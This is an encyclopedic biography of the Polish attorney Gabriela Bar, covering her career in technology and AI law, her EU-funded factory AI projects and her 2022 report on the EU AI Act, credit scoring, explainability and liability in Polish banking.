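# Gabriela Bar: career of a Polish lawyer in technology and AI law

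## Legal education, qualification and the two law firms

Gabriela Bar is a Polish attorney-at-law (*radca prawny*) with a doctorate in law who advises on new technologies and artificial intelligence. She founded the law firm Gabriela Bar Law & AI. According to *Gabriela Bar*, a speaker profile from the cybersecurity conference CYBERSEC Forum, she also works as an AI ethics adviser in EU projects, which means she checks publicly funded research against ethical and legal requirements. She was previously managing partner of another firm, Szostek_Bar i Partnerzy. Most public information about her career comes from short biographies like this one, which she or her hosts supplied. They agree on the outline but give few dates.

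### The profession and the two EU laws

Poland has two main regulated professions for practising lawyers, attorney-at-law and advocate (*adwokat*), and the usual route into both is much the same. A candidate earns a master's degree in law, passes an entrance examination, trains for three years and passes a state examination. A regional chamber then adds the new lawyer to its list. A doctor of law may go straight to the state examination without the training.

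Attorneys-at-law began as in-house lawyers for state enterprises, and only advocates could defend people in criminal cases. Attorneys-at-law have been able to do so too since 2015. The main remaining difference is that attorneys-at-law, unlike advocates, may take salaried jobs in company legal departments, though those who do generally give up criminal defence. The distinction hardly matters for someone who negotiates software contracts. Each profession still has its own chambers and national leadership. The National Bar Council of Attorneys-at-Law, for instance, has issued its members with recommendations on using AI tools, prepared with Microsoft and others.

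Two EU laws come up throughout Bar's later work. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and sets duties according to risk. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), it prohibits some uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements, including human oversight, for high-risk systems, such as those in employment or healthcare. It applies directly in Poland, where, according to Legal 500, the national AI Systems Act deliberately adds no definition of AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data and limits fully automated decisions about people.

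### Education and the two firms

Bar studied at the Faculty of Law, Administration and Economics of the University of Wrocław and at Kozminski University, a private business university in Warsaw. Both degrees appear in the author notes to Szostek and Bar's report on AI in banking, *Zastosowanie sztucznej inteligencji w bankowości* (2022), and in a webinar announcement from the Kraków chamber of attorneys-at-law, OIRP Kraków's *Radczyni prawna w świecie nowych technologii* (2023). Neither text gives the years, what she studied at Kozminski, the subject of her doctorate or the date of her admission to the profession. She had the doctorate by 2017, when the Wrocław law journal Prawo Mediów Elektronicznych ("Electronic Media Law") listed her among its authors as "dr Gabriela Bar". The table of contents of the 2013 issue gives no titles for any author, so it doesn't show whether she had the doctorate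 by then.

Three dated sources list Bar as managing partner of Szostek_Bar i Partnerzy (the underscore is part of the name): a list of women in AI for a June 2022 conference, the banking report's author notes from August 2022, and the Kraków announcement from March 2023. None of them shows when she took up the post.

Her partner in the firm was Dariusz Szostek, a law professor at the University of Silesia. The banking report's notes list him as the firm's founder and a partner, and her as the managing partner. They also mention his books on blockchain and legal technology, and his part in designing Poland's "e-court", which handles claims online. In 2013, nine years before the banking report, Szostek was editorial secretary of the journal Prawo Mediów Elektronicznych when it opened an issue with an article by Bar.

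The Kraków webinar was for lawyers choosing a specialism or thinking of changing one. Bar and two colleagues were to describe how they had come to work in technology law, and the programme also listed the choice between a boutique firm and a corporation. Bar was then the managing partner of a firm that bore her name. She later set up her own practice.

The date of that move is uncertain. *Gabriela Bar*, an undated first-person author note on the bookseller AbeBooks' site, introduces her as founder of Gabriela Bar Law & AI. It mentions a professional listing for 2025 but not the one she later received for 2026, so it probably dates from around 2025. She would then have founded the firm between March 2023 and roughly 2025.

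The older firm's name still appeared in 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *Legal Hackathon 2025* (2025), the jury page of a competition for legal software, describes one juror as "partner and founder" of Szostek-Bar i Partnerzy and an expert for the European Parliament's AI observatory, which fits Szostek. The firm may have kept the name after Bar started her own, or somebody may have reused an old biography.

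The profiles give few details about the new firm. CYBERSEC Forum lists her there as "Legal Counsel, Founder of the Law Firm" and gives her field as new technology law and the law and ethics of AI. In her own note, she highlights her work as an independent ethics adviser and ethics mentor in EU-funded AI projects. Neither text mentions partners or clients.

### From electronic contracts to AI

Before working on AI, Bar wrote a 2013 article in Prawo Mediów Elektronicznych about push notifications, the messages that an app's operator sends from its server to a user's phone, whether or not the app is open. Games used them heavily, often to tell players they had just received a gift. Phone owners could already choose whether to allow such messages, but Bar thought this protection inadequate because it depended on the device and its settings. She examined what Polish law required of the company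 sending the message.

Her answer started from the 2002 Act on providing services by electronic means, which regulates "commercial information", roughly anything used to promote goods, services or a business's image. Since the definition does not depend on the technology used, Bar concluded that it covers promotional push messages as well as advertising e-mails. A push message must therefore be recognisable as advertising and identify the business behind it. Bar noted that a push message appears only once and the user cannot save it to read later, so the message itself has to include the required details, most often as a link.

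EU law let a company send electronic advertising to its existing customers as long as they could object. Poland had not adopted that exception, so senders needed explicit consent in advance. Bar took a rather strict view of the gift messages. She concluded that offering a box to refuse the gift was not enough, that the player had to tick a box to accept it, and that leaving this box empty had to have no consequences.

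The last part of the article concerned profiling, which Bar defined as collecting and combining information about a person and then treating that person according to the resulting profile. Without consent, a company could combine only data on how people used its service, and only after removing everything that identified the user or the device, including the login, IP address and phone number. Bar reasoned that personalised notifications need consent because they have to reach a particular user's phone and make little sense unless they draw on that user's activity. In her view, the user must give this consent to the company itself, not through a general phone setting, because the company builds the profile and is responsible for the data.

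The GDPR has since replaced much of the data protection law she was applying, but the article is still the best evidence of how she worked at the time. She broke a new product feature down into the things it did and looked for the existing rule that governed each one. She also came close to the question of what a business may do to people based on a profile, which matters a great deal in AI regulation.

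Bar's other early writing was on related subjects. *Świadczenie usług drogą elektroniczną i ochrona konsumenta w Sieci*, which she wrote with Wojciech Lamik and the national chamber of attorneys-at-law published, covered the duties of online businesses, again under the 2002 Act, and their customers' rights under the Consumer Rights Act of May 2014. Her 2017 contribution to Prawo Mediów Elektronicznych covered changes to the electronic payment-order procedure, in which a creditor files a money claim online and the court can issue an order to pay without a hearing. Szostek had helped to design the e-court that handles these claims.

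By August 2022 Bar was describing herself, in the author notes to Szostek and Bar, as an "enthusiast" of new technologies, especially AI, and an "experienced expert" in electronic contracts, e-commerce, the legal side of introducing IT systems, data protection and information security. The Kraków profile of March 2023 keeps this division between enthusiasm and expertise, with small changes of wording. The later CYBERSEC Forum profile no longer calls her an enthusiast and describes her as an expert in technology law "as well as AI law and ethics". It omits electronic contracts and e-commerce, and mentions data protection only among the subjects on which she publishes.

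Her own count of years fits this sequence reasonably well. In the note at AbeBooks she claims over 20 years of practice in new technology law, "including AI, IoT and digital services", and over five years in AI law and ethics. (IoT, the internet of things, means everyday devices with a network connection.) The five years are probably the latest part of the twenty, since the longer figure already includes AI. If the note dates from about 2025, she began in technology law around 2005 at the latest and, on her account, turned to AI around 2020, shortly before the European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The earlier publications support the longer figure back to 2013, but her own statement is the only evidence for the years before that.

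### Recognitions

Bar's recent profiles mention three distinctions, and the selectors went about their work differently in each case.

The first is a list that the magazine *Forbes Women* draws up with the Women in Law Foundation. Its Polish name is "25 prawniczek w biznesie", literally "25 women lawyers in business", as in the title of Rödl & Partner's press release about a partner on the list, *Monika Behrens na liście „25 prawniczek w biznesie” magazynu Forbes Women* (2021). Bar calls it "25 Women in Business Law" in her own note. At CYBERSEC Forum it appears as "25 Best Business Lawyers", a translation that adds "best" and, by omitting "women", makes the list sound like a ranking of the whole profession.

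The list first came out in October 2021. Its jury considered professional achievement, support for other women in the law and pro bono work, according to Rödl & Partner's *Monika Behrens recognised as one of 25 most prominent women lawyers* (2021). By the fourth edition there was an application procedure, described in OIRP Kraków's *Lista prawniczek Forbes Women i Fundacji Women in Law 2024* (2024). Candidates sent in a form with two letters of recommendation from employers, clients or other bodies they had served, and competed in nine categories, three of them for law firms of different sizes. The jury was to pay special attention to work that supported other women and to pro bono projects. OIRP Kraków's *V edycja Listy Najwybitniejszych Polskich Prawniczek* (2025) describes much the same procedure a year later, for what was by then called a list of the most outstanding Polish women lawyers.

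Neither of Bar's profiles gives the year she was on the *Forbes* list. The author notes of August 2022 mention another award but not *Forbes*, which would be odd if she had been on the 2021 list. A second list of 25 followed in October 2022, and two lawyers from a rule-of-law initiative celebrated being on it in Wolne Sądy's *Lawyers of the Free Courts ranked among 25 women lawyers in business* (2022). Bar was most likely on that list or the next, but this is inferred from an omission in a biography and could easily be wrong.

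The August 2022 notes do include one award, TOP100 Women in AI in Poland, and its date is certain. The Perspektywy educational foundation compiled the list for its technology conference in June 2022. The organisers explained in Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit's *Women in AI* (2022) that they wanted to present role models for younger women. Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit's *Top 100 Women in AI* (2022) has ten categories, from research to culture, and lists Bar as one of five women under "Ethical AI". The five included Natalia Domagała, who then headed data and AI ethics at a British government office, and Aleksandra Iskra-Nowiszewska, who ran an advocate's practice. Most of the hundred were researchers, engineers or managers. The list describes each entry as a "nomination", and a jury under Professor Aleksandra Przegalińska then chose ten of the hundred for awards. Bar's profiles claim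 only a place among the hundred.

The Lexology Index, formerly Who's Who Legal, is an international directory of lawyers and other experts. Bar's own note mentions its AI guide for 2025, and CYBERSEC Forum mentions its AI report for 2026. According to Lexology's *Research methodology*, researchers look for candidates, and companies and law firms can recommend others. The researchers then survey and interview practitioners in the field, collect client feedback, compare it with data on each candidate's record and weigh everything with an in-house algorithm. Nominees may also submit client references. Fewer than half of the candidates are included, every entry is reviewed each year, and the publisher says that money plays no part in selection.

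Of the three distinctions, this one is the best evidence of how clients and other lawyers regard her work, and she has now had it for two years running. However, the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it weighs a client's praise against a case record. The index also sorts people into tiers, with "Global Elite Thought Leader" for about 5% of those ranked and "Recommended" further down, and neither profile gives Bar's tier. The phrase "one of the world's leading experts" in the conference profile would fit almost anyone in the directory, since Lexology describes even its "Recommended" practitioners as leaders in their field.

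## University posts, EU research projects and professional bodies

While she ran Szostek_Bar i Partnerzy, Bar also worked for two universities on EU-funded research into AI in factories. The speaker profile that OIRP Kraków published in March 2023 lists her as an assistant professor (*adiunkt*, a post that usually goes to someone with a doctorate) at the University of Opole for the SHOP4CF project and at the University of Silesia in Katowice for the MAS4AI project. Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020, funded both projects. The profile gives no start date for either post, but the projects began in January and October 2020, which fits Bar's own account of how long she has worked on AI.

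### SHOP4CF at the University of Opole

SHOP4CF is short for "Smart Human Oriented Platform for Connected Factories". The Technical University of Munich led the project, which ran from January 2020 to December 2023, according to VTT, a Finnish research centre that took part. University of Opole's *Research projects* lists 20 partners and a budget of €16 million, including €15 million from the EU. Bosch, Volkswagen, Siemens and Arçelik, a Turkish maker of household appliances, ran the trials.

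The partners wanted to make automation easier for manufacturers to adopt. SHOP4CF offered separate software components that a factory could choose and combine through an online marketplace, whereas firms that want robots to work beside their staff often have to commission a system from scratch. CORDIS's *Smart Human Oriented Platform for Connected Factories*, the last progress report in the EU's database of research projects, lists 26 of these components, 8 support tools and 4 large pilots. Outside teams carried out another 33 experiments. The project's papers include one on augmented reality for people who work with robots and another on a component that keeps a robot's risk analysis up to date.

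The University of Opole supplied the project's lawyers, hiring a team specifically for it under Dariusz Szostek, Bar's partner in the law firm. According to the university, their work covered the status of personal and non-personal data, guidelines on complying with the GDPR and other privacy rules, software licences, and the use of AI under national law and the EU rules then in preparation. The team gave the engineers recommendations and continuing advice, and was preparing a book on the legal aspects of automation.

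Licensing was a problem for this kind of product because a factory that combines components from four suppliers takes on four sets of terms. Some open-source licences also require anyone who distributes a combined program to release its code on the same terms, which a company may not want to do. According to CORDIS, the finished platform came with licence models and a specification of users' rights and warranties, and the partners signed an agreement on their rights and duties after the project's end. These results closely match Opole's brief.

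The ethical work is harder to attribute. CORDIS lists two editions of the project report "Ethical guidelines for connected factories", which cover privacy, the GDPR and information sharing, and credits both to the whole consortium. VTT's researchers wrote the published papers on the subject, including *Co-creation of Ethical Guidelines for Designing Digital Solutions to Support Industrial Work* (Heikkilä, Lammi and Aromaa, 2023), which sets out twelve guidelines under six themes.

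Bar's individual contribution is unknown. Her profile lists the post but not the tasks, while Opole's page describes the tasks but names only Szostek. Neither is an author of any of the 17 papers that CORDIS lists for the project, but this means little because the team's main job was to advise the engineers. The available evidence shows only that she belonged to a small legal team with a clear brief and had already worked on two of its four areas, data protection and AI.

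### MAS4AI at the University of Silesia

The second project's full name is "Multi-Agent Systems for Pervasive Artificial Intelligence for assisting Humans in Modular Production Environments". The grant ran from 1 October 2020 to 30 September 2023, according to GSI's *MAS4AI*, an entry in a German research centre's repository, so it fell entirely within SHOP4CF's four years. The coordinator was based in Kaiserslautern, Germany. *MAS4AI*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), lists partners including Volkswagen, the Dutch research organisation TNO, several manufacturers and software firms, and the University of Silesia.

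MAS4AI dealt with factories that make customised goods and so have to keep changing their routes, tools and settings to fill individual orders. According to CORDIS's *AI solutions for mass customisation*, the partners set out to build a system in which many AI programs, called agents, coordinate these changes.

Each agent has a limited job. Some control machines and transport units, and a planning agent draws up the schedule. A "deviation agent" compares the schedule with what is happening on the factory floor and alerts the planning agent when the plan needs to change. Every agent has a description in a standard format, so that agents from different suppliers can find each other and exchange information. CORDIS's *Multi-Agent Systems for Pervasive Artificial Intelligence for assisting Humans in Modular Production* also lists the test sites, which were a model factory in Kaiserslautern and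 five pilots in bicycles, cars, wood processing, bearings and contract manufacturing. The partners aimed to produce tested prototypes rather than a finished product, and to keep people in control of the AI.

At least some of the project's legal work went into a report called "Ethics framework". CORDIS describes it as covering the legal and privacy aspects of using AI in the pilots, and lists no authors. The Silesian lawyers very probably had a large part in it, since Bar's post was in the law faculty and most of the other partners were manufacturers, engineering institutes or software firms. A seminar is the only MAS4AI work that certainly carries her name.

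### The "Data in Smart Factory" seminar

Bar led the seminar on Zoom, in English, on 14 December 2021. Its subtitle listed personal data protection, automated decision-making and the explainability of AI. The University of Silesia's notice, *"Data in Smart Factory" online seminar* (2021), gives no examples of what she discussed, so the example that follows is only an illustration.

Suppose a bicycle factory uses software to assign the day's tasks. The software records how long each worker takes to fit a set of gears and how many bicycles come back for correction. It then gives the gear work, which pays a bonus, to the people it predicts will do it best. One worker was slow for most of March because of a sore wrist. The wrist has healed, but the software still assigns her to packing.

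Her assembly times are personal data, even if the system stores them under a badge number, because the factory can tell whose badge it is. A reading from an electric screwdriver may start out as machine data and become personal once someone matches it to the shift roster. Under the GDPR, the prediction itself is profiling. The definition, which Bolognini (2019) reproduces in conference slides, expressly includes analysing or predicting a person's performance at work.

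The employer needs a legal basis for all this. AI4Media's *Initial analysis of the legal and ethical framework of trusted AI* (2022), a report from another EU-funded project, discusses the options, including consent, various kinds of necessity and the employer's legitimate interests. Bar's 2013 article on push notifications had relied heavily on consent, but consent is a much weaker basis in a factory, where an employee can hardly refuse her manager freely. The employer is also bound by the purpose for which it collected the data. It cannot simply use screwdriver readings to rank workers if it gathered them to decide when to service the tools. A study for the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2020), discusses this tension between AI, which often benefits from more data and new uses of it, and a law that restricts both.

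Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Sending someone to one workbench instead of another probably falls outside the rule, but losing a bonus month after month might well come under it. The factory also cannot avoid the rule by having a supervisor approve every list unread, because the human involvement has to be real.

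There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person keeps some protection in each case. An employer relying on the contract or consent must let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). The worker in the example could explain about her wrist and ask a manager to review the decision.

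To do that, she has to know that the March figures were the problem. That depends on explainability, the degree to which people can be told why an AI system produced a given result. The GDPR doesn't use the word, but it requires the employer to tell her that it uses automated decision-making, what consequences this may have, and "meaningful information about the logic involved". AI4Media therefore treats explainability together with the GDPR's transparency duties.

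How hard it is to explain a decision depends on the technique behind it. MAS4AI used three: searching for the best solution to a planning problem, reasoning from stored knowledge, and machine learning. If the factory follows a written rule, such as giving the gears to anyone with fewer than two corrections per hundred bicycles, a supervisor can read it out. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of measurements in a way that even its developers cannot put into a sentence. Publishing the formula would not help the worker much. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and that it could be enough to tell people how different data about them would have changed the result. In the factory, that might mean telling the worker that she would have been given the gear work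 if the system had left out the data from March.

The seminar took place eight months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which classed the use of AI to allocate tasks at work as high-risk. The MAS4AI partners demonstrated their first working prototype in the same month as the seminar.

### Teaching and research centres

The seminar notice describes Bar as a lecturer at the University of Silesia's Faculty of Law and Administration. CYBERSEC Forum's later profile calls her an "academic lecturer" but doesn't name a university. None of her profiles names a course, so it is unclear what she has taught or how much. Only the 2023 Kraków profile lists her two assistant professorships. They belonged to projects that ended that year, so she probably no longer holds them.

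In March 2023 Bar was also a research associate of two university centres. The first, CyberScience in Katowice (the Silesian Centre for Legal Engineering, Technology and Digital Competence), brings together the University of Silesia, the Silesian University of Technology, the University of Economics in Katowice and NASK, a state research institute for computer networks. The University of Silesia's *About studies* (2022) describes two postgraduate courses there, one on cybersecurity management and the other on tokenisation and automation in the digital economy. Students watch the lectures in advance, attend online workshops at weekends and write their final thesis as a team during a three-day hackathon. Szostek sat on the scientific council for these courses but Bar did not, though she may have taught on them.

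The second centre, the Research Centre for Legal and Economic Issues of Electronic Communication (known by its Polish initials, CBKE), belongs to the law faculty in Wrocław where Bar had studied. Professor Jacek Gołaczyński headed it in the academic year 2019/2020, according to the lecture slides of Kotecka-Kral (2019), *Elektroniczny obrót gospodarczy i jego bezpieczeństwo* ("Electronic commerce and its security"). The centre's field is close to Bar's earlier work on online services and electronic contracts, while CyberScience is closer to the factory projects. No source describes what she did for either centre.

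Szostek founded the firm that Bar managed, led the Opole team and was a professor at the Silesian university that employed her for MAS4AI. Her two university posts from these years are therefore weaker evidence of her standing with independent employers than they might seem. Her work as an ethics adviser, which she did alongside running her own firm, looks more independent of him.

### Ethics adviser in EU projects

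In her author note at AbeBooks, Bar claims the roles of ethics adviser and ethics mentor. These roles belong to the EU's system for checking research and differ from the posts at Opole and Katowice.

Researchers who apply for EU money assess the ethical issues in their own proposal before reviewers screen it. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) describes these steps for the programme that succeeded Horizon 2020. If the issues are serious or complex, outside experts examine the proposal more closely. They can set requirements for the project, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser or board.

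According to a 2023 training presentation from FFG, Austria's research funding agency, whether a project should have an ethics adviser or board depends on the number and severity of the ethical issues and on the researchers' own ability to deal with them. A board suits larger grants and more difficult questions, and a single adviser is enough for the rest. A mentor is a lighter arrangement and need not come from outside the project. Reviewers may recommend a mentor for a proposal they have cleared, or require one for a proposal they have cleared on conditions.

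An adviser mostly reads plans and documents and asks awkward questions about them. In a factory trial with sensors on workers' wrists, for instance, she might ask whether workers can refuse to take part without their supervisor finding out, who will see the recordings and when they will be deleted. She would also check documents like the model consent forms that SHOP4CF prepared for its user studies. She then tells the researchers what to change and reports on whether they have done so.

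She also has to be independent, which according to FFG excludes anyone who collaborates with the group involved or whose situation could otherwise cast doubt on their independence. Bar could hardly have been the independent adviser to SHOP4CF or MAS4AI while a partner university employed her on the project. Her advisory work must therefore have been for other projects, but neither her note nor the CYBERSEC Forum profile names any. This isn't suspicious, because ethics reports in EU projects are often confidential, but outsiders cannot tell how many projects she has advised or what she changed in them.

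### Professional bodies

Three profiles list Bar's memberships at different times, and comparing them gives a rough chronology. The latest is undated but mentions a 2026 directory.

| Body | University of Silesia, December 2021 | OIRP Kraków, March 2023 | CYBERSEC Forum, about 2026 | Stated role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish Information Processing Society | – | – | Yes | Responsible for legal aspects in its AI section |
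| IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems | Yes | Yes | – | Member of the legal committee |
| New Technologies Commission, Federation of European Bars | – | Yes | Yes | Member |
| Association for New Technology Law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Member |
| Women in AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Member |
| Association of AI Ethicists | – | – | Yes | Member |
| AI4EU, an EU-funded AI platform | Yes | – | – | Member |

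The first entry, the Polish Information Processing Society, is the only one listed with a specific duty. Bar is responsible for legal matters in its Section on Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence. The society, an association for people who work in computing, was already a partner of CyberScience's postgraduate courses when she was a research associate there. That may be how she became involved, but no profile includes an explanation.

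The IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is an international body that also writes technical standards. Its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems is best known for *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations for engineers. Two profiles mention Bar's seat on the legal committee, but neither describes her contribution. The latest profile omits both the committee and AI4EU, but it introduces its list with "among others", so she may not have left either.

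The Federation of European Bars links lawyers' professional organisations across Europe. Bar belongs to its New Technologies Commission, whose president is Maria Dymitruk, another Polish attorney-at-law, according to MakoLab's *Maria Dymitruk* and Legal 500. Dymitruk has also worked at the CBKE centre in Wrocław.

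## The 2022 banking report and her account of the EU AI Act

Bar's longest published work on AI is the August 2022 report on its use in Polish banks. Szostek and Bar wrote it with Rafał Prabucki, a lawyer and engineer who assisted on both factory projects, and Michał Nowakowski, an attorney-at-law in financial technology. The Warsaw Institute of Banking, a foundation, commissioned it under a contract with the University of Silesia, and Szostek led the project.

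The chapters are unsigned, so the report's positions belong to all four co-authors. The pages on blockchain repeatedly cite Szostek, those on risk models cite Nowakowski, and the chapter on transparency cites a 2020 article by Bar. This is only weak evidence of who wrote what, because co-authors cite each other anyway.

### Is a credit-scoring model AI?

The 2022 banking report first had to define AI, because the duties in the draft AI Act of April 2021 applied only to "AI systems". Much of what banks called AI in 2022 was robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed office steps such as copying figures between forms. The report didn't count this as AI and warned that calling it AI made banks look more advanced than they were.

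In an invented case that illustrates their analysis, a woman asks her bank for 30,000 złoty to replace a boiler. The bank's model, trained on thousands of earlier loans, predicts that she won't repay, and the system automatically refuses her. The prediction is wrong because a credit register still shows a debt she cleared two years ago.

The report identifies five conditions in the draft Act's definition, all of which software had to meet to be an AI system. The model in the example meets all five, and it would also meet the final Act's definition, which differs in several places.

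| Condition in the 2022 report | The bank's model | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| It is software | Yes | It is a "machine-based system" |
| Its developers used a technique on the draft's list | Yes, machine learning | No list, but the system must infer from its input how to produce its output |
| It serves a purpose that people defined | Yes, predicting repayment | The purpose may be explicit or implicit |
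| It produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions | Yes, a prediction and a refusal | The same kinds of output |
| Its output affects its surroundings | Yes, she gets no loan | The output can influence physical or virtual surroundings |

The change to the second condition matters most. The draft's list included statistical methods and expert systems, so even a simple scoring formula would have qualified. The final Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote. Software that adds up points set by a manager, such as two for a steady job and one for a savings account, is probably no longer an AI system. Kozłowski (2024), in *Akt w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji w praktyce*, compares the final definition with the earlier versions and considers its practical meaning.

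An AI system did not face heavy duties merely because it met the definition. The 2022 banking report noted that a model for calculating a bank's capital needs could be an AI system without being high-risk. The draft did list credit scoring of private individuals as a high-risk use. According to its preamble, credit scores affect people's access to housing, electricity and telephone services, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

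The draft exempted small providers that built such a system for their own use. The final Act replaces that exemption with one for systems that detect financial fraud. The model used for the boiler loan falls under neither exemption, so it is high-risk in both versions.

### Data, human review and explanations

The proposed rules required training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The final Act keeps that phrase. The woman was refused because of a bad record about her, but a model can also learn from bad records about other people. If a bank refused nearly everyone from one district for years, it has few examples of people there who repaid.

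Payment records can also reveal a customer's religion or politics, for instance through a regular transfer to a parish. Polish banking law bars such sensitive data from automated credit decisions, but the draft AI Act let providers use it, with safeguards, to find and correct bias. The final Act allows this under tighter conditions. The exception makes sense because a bank can hardly check whether its model disadvantages disabled applicants without knowing which applicants are disabled.

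The 2022 banking report concluded that banks were fairly well placed to meet the new data rules. Banking law already required them to manage risk and control their internal processes, and the draft let them build several of the AI duties into those systems.

The 2022 banking report calls for a stop button, someone with the authority to press it, and staff who can take over the work by hand. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. An analyst who sees 200 recommended refusals a day may stop looking at the files. In the boiler case, a reviewer can correct the mistake by opening the register entry, but will repeat it if they see only the score.

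Ben Green, a researcher whose 2022 article the report cites, is more sceptical. He argues that people are generally poor at overseeing algorithms and that requiring them to do so can make a faulty system look acceptable. His evidence concerns government algorithms, but a bank analyst with a long queue is in much the same position. The report's call for training and clear responsibilities only partly answers his objection.

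The chapter on transparency distinguishes it from explainability. A model is transparent if its developers can describe its structure, equations and assumptions well enough for others to understand it. Explainability concerns only the reasons for a single result.

The second idea was already law for credit. Polish banks may make fully automated credit decisions, but applicants can demand an explanation, a human review and a chance to give their own view. In 2020 the Polish Financial Supervision Authority (KNF) said lenders should give refused applicants individual, detailed information, including how to remove the obstacle to getting credit.

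The report therefore concludes that a bank need not reveal its algorithm, which may be a trade secret and which applicants could exploit. The bank does need to know which data counted and how much. In the example, a good explanation would be that the register shows an unpaid debt and that the applicant should have the entry corrected if she has paid it. This position is close to what the EU's Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case in 2025, and the final AI Act adds its own right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems.

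The same chapter cites Bar's article *Przejrzystość, w tym wyjaśnialność, jako wymóg prawny dla systemów Sztucznej Inteligencji* ("Transparency, including explainability, as a legal requirement for AI systems"), published in the law journal Monitor Prawniczy in 2020. The citation supports the point that an explanation should suit its audience, so customers and engineers should get different ones. The date fits her own account of when she turned to AI.

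The 2022 banking report accepted the common view that making a model easier to explain can make it less accurate, and it recommended a proportionate balance. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that view. She has argued since 2019 that, with structured data such as credit histories, models that people can understand often predict about as well as opaque ones. If she is right, a bank has little justification for using a model it can't explain to refuse someone credit.

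### Who answers for the wrong refusal?

The woman's quickest remedy is the review, in which she shows that she paid the debt and a bank employee makes a new decision. But suppose the boiler failed in the meantime and she borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, which cost her an extra 2,500 złoty. According to the 2022 report, Polish law had no single set of rules for harm caused by AI, and it was unclear which of the companies involved should pay. Only people and companies could be liable, not the system itself.

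Ordinary liability in Poland depends on fault. A claimant would have to prove the bank's fault, as well as the harmful event, the loss and the causal link between them. The bank could reply that it had tested the model properly and could not have foreseen the error. The report raised the concern that this defence would succeed so often that operators of AI would escape liability altogether.

They therefore favoured strict liability, under which the operator pays for harm its system causes even if the operator took care, or rules like those for dangerous products. Polish law already imposes strict liability on businesses such as mines and airports. They thought extending it to AI was the right direction but saw no clear legal basis for doing so.

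There is a good case against strict liability for credit decisions. A bank that checks its model carefully would owe as much for an error as one that never checked, and might respond by lending less to anyone with an unusual file. Nobody has a general right to a loan, so a court would also first have to decide when a refusal counts as harm. The authors' argument is stronger for a machine that injures someone than for a bank that refuses a loan.

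In September 2022, a month after the report, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have kept fault-based liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's output. Victims might need such help because, as Bieda (2024) explains, AI systems are complex, autonomous and opaque, so it can be extremely difficult to find out who is liable and to prove a claim. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

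That leaves the woman in roughly the same position as in 2022. In May 2026, Chambers still described the users of an AI system, its providers or both as liable to third parties in Poland.

Product liability law has changed more. The 1985 directive discussed in the report did not clearly cover software. It also excused a producer if the defect arose after the sale, a rule less suited to AI models that keep learning than to products that stay the same. Its replacement, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects in updates under their control. Courts may also presume a defect where the technology makes one too hard to prove. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

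They would still not help her, or the typical victim of a bad credit score, because a higher interest bill is a purely financial loss. The new directive, the largest reform of AI liability since the report, covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but it excludes purely financial losses, as the old directive did.

Her best claim for money is probably under the GDPR, which the report mentions only briefly. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people claim compensation for a breach, including for distress. She could claim against the register, which kept the old debt on file, and perhaps against the bank. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on its score, so the agency can't simply say that the decision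 was the bank's.

Regulators could also impose fines, though none of the money would go to her. In 2022 the KNF could fine a bank up to 10% of its revenue, and the data protection authority could impose up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. The draft AI Act capped fines at €30 million or 6%. The final Act raises the cap to €35 million or 7% for prohibited uses, but sets it at €15 million or 3% for breaches of most high-risk duties.

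If the fault lay in software the bank had bought, the bank could try to recover its losses from the supplier. The 2022 report warned that banks often have few suppliers to choose from and may have to accept their terms, including the use of foreign law. A bank could therefore compensate the customer but be unable to pass on the cost.

### Recommendations and the final Act

The report ends with nine recommendations for banks and five for the Polish Bank Association, the industry's main organisation. Banks should put a board member in charge of AI, set up mixed teams of specialists, adopt a strategy for AI or data, create an ethics committee, train staff and check existing systems for AI risks. The association should form a working group, write industry guidelines and add new technology to its code of banking ethics. The report acknowledges that these recommendations are rather general. A compliance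 officer would get more practical help from the pages on credit decisions.

They also advised banks to follow much of the draft AI Act early, as good practice, although its wording was still changing. This was sensible advice, since the final Act kept the requirements on risk management, data and human oversight. The law journal article *Obowiązki podmiotów odpowiedzialnych za systemy SI* explains that the final Act also sets out separate duties for importers, distributors and "deployers", the organisations that use a system. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and must also assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

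The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. According to Chambers, late technical standards were one of the main reasons. The postponement was still only a proposal in May 2026, so a bank's deadline depends on whether it was later adopted.

Poland was also still preparing its own enforcement. By May 2026 the government had finished a draft law that would create an AI Development and Security Committee, which could cut a company's fine by 20% to 90% if the company cooperated and fixed the problem. The KNF was still expected to issue recommendations on AI, almost four years after the 2022 banking report had urged the Polish Bank Association to start talking to supervisors about industry guidelines.

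### The podcast interview

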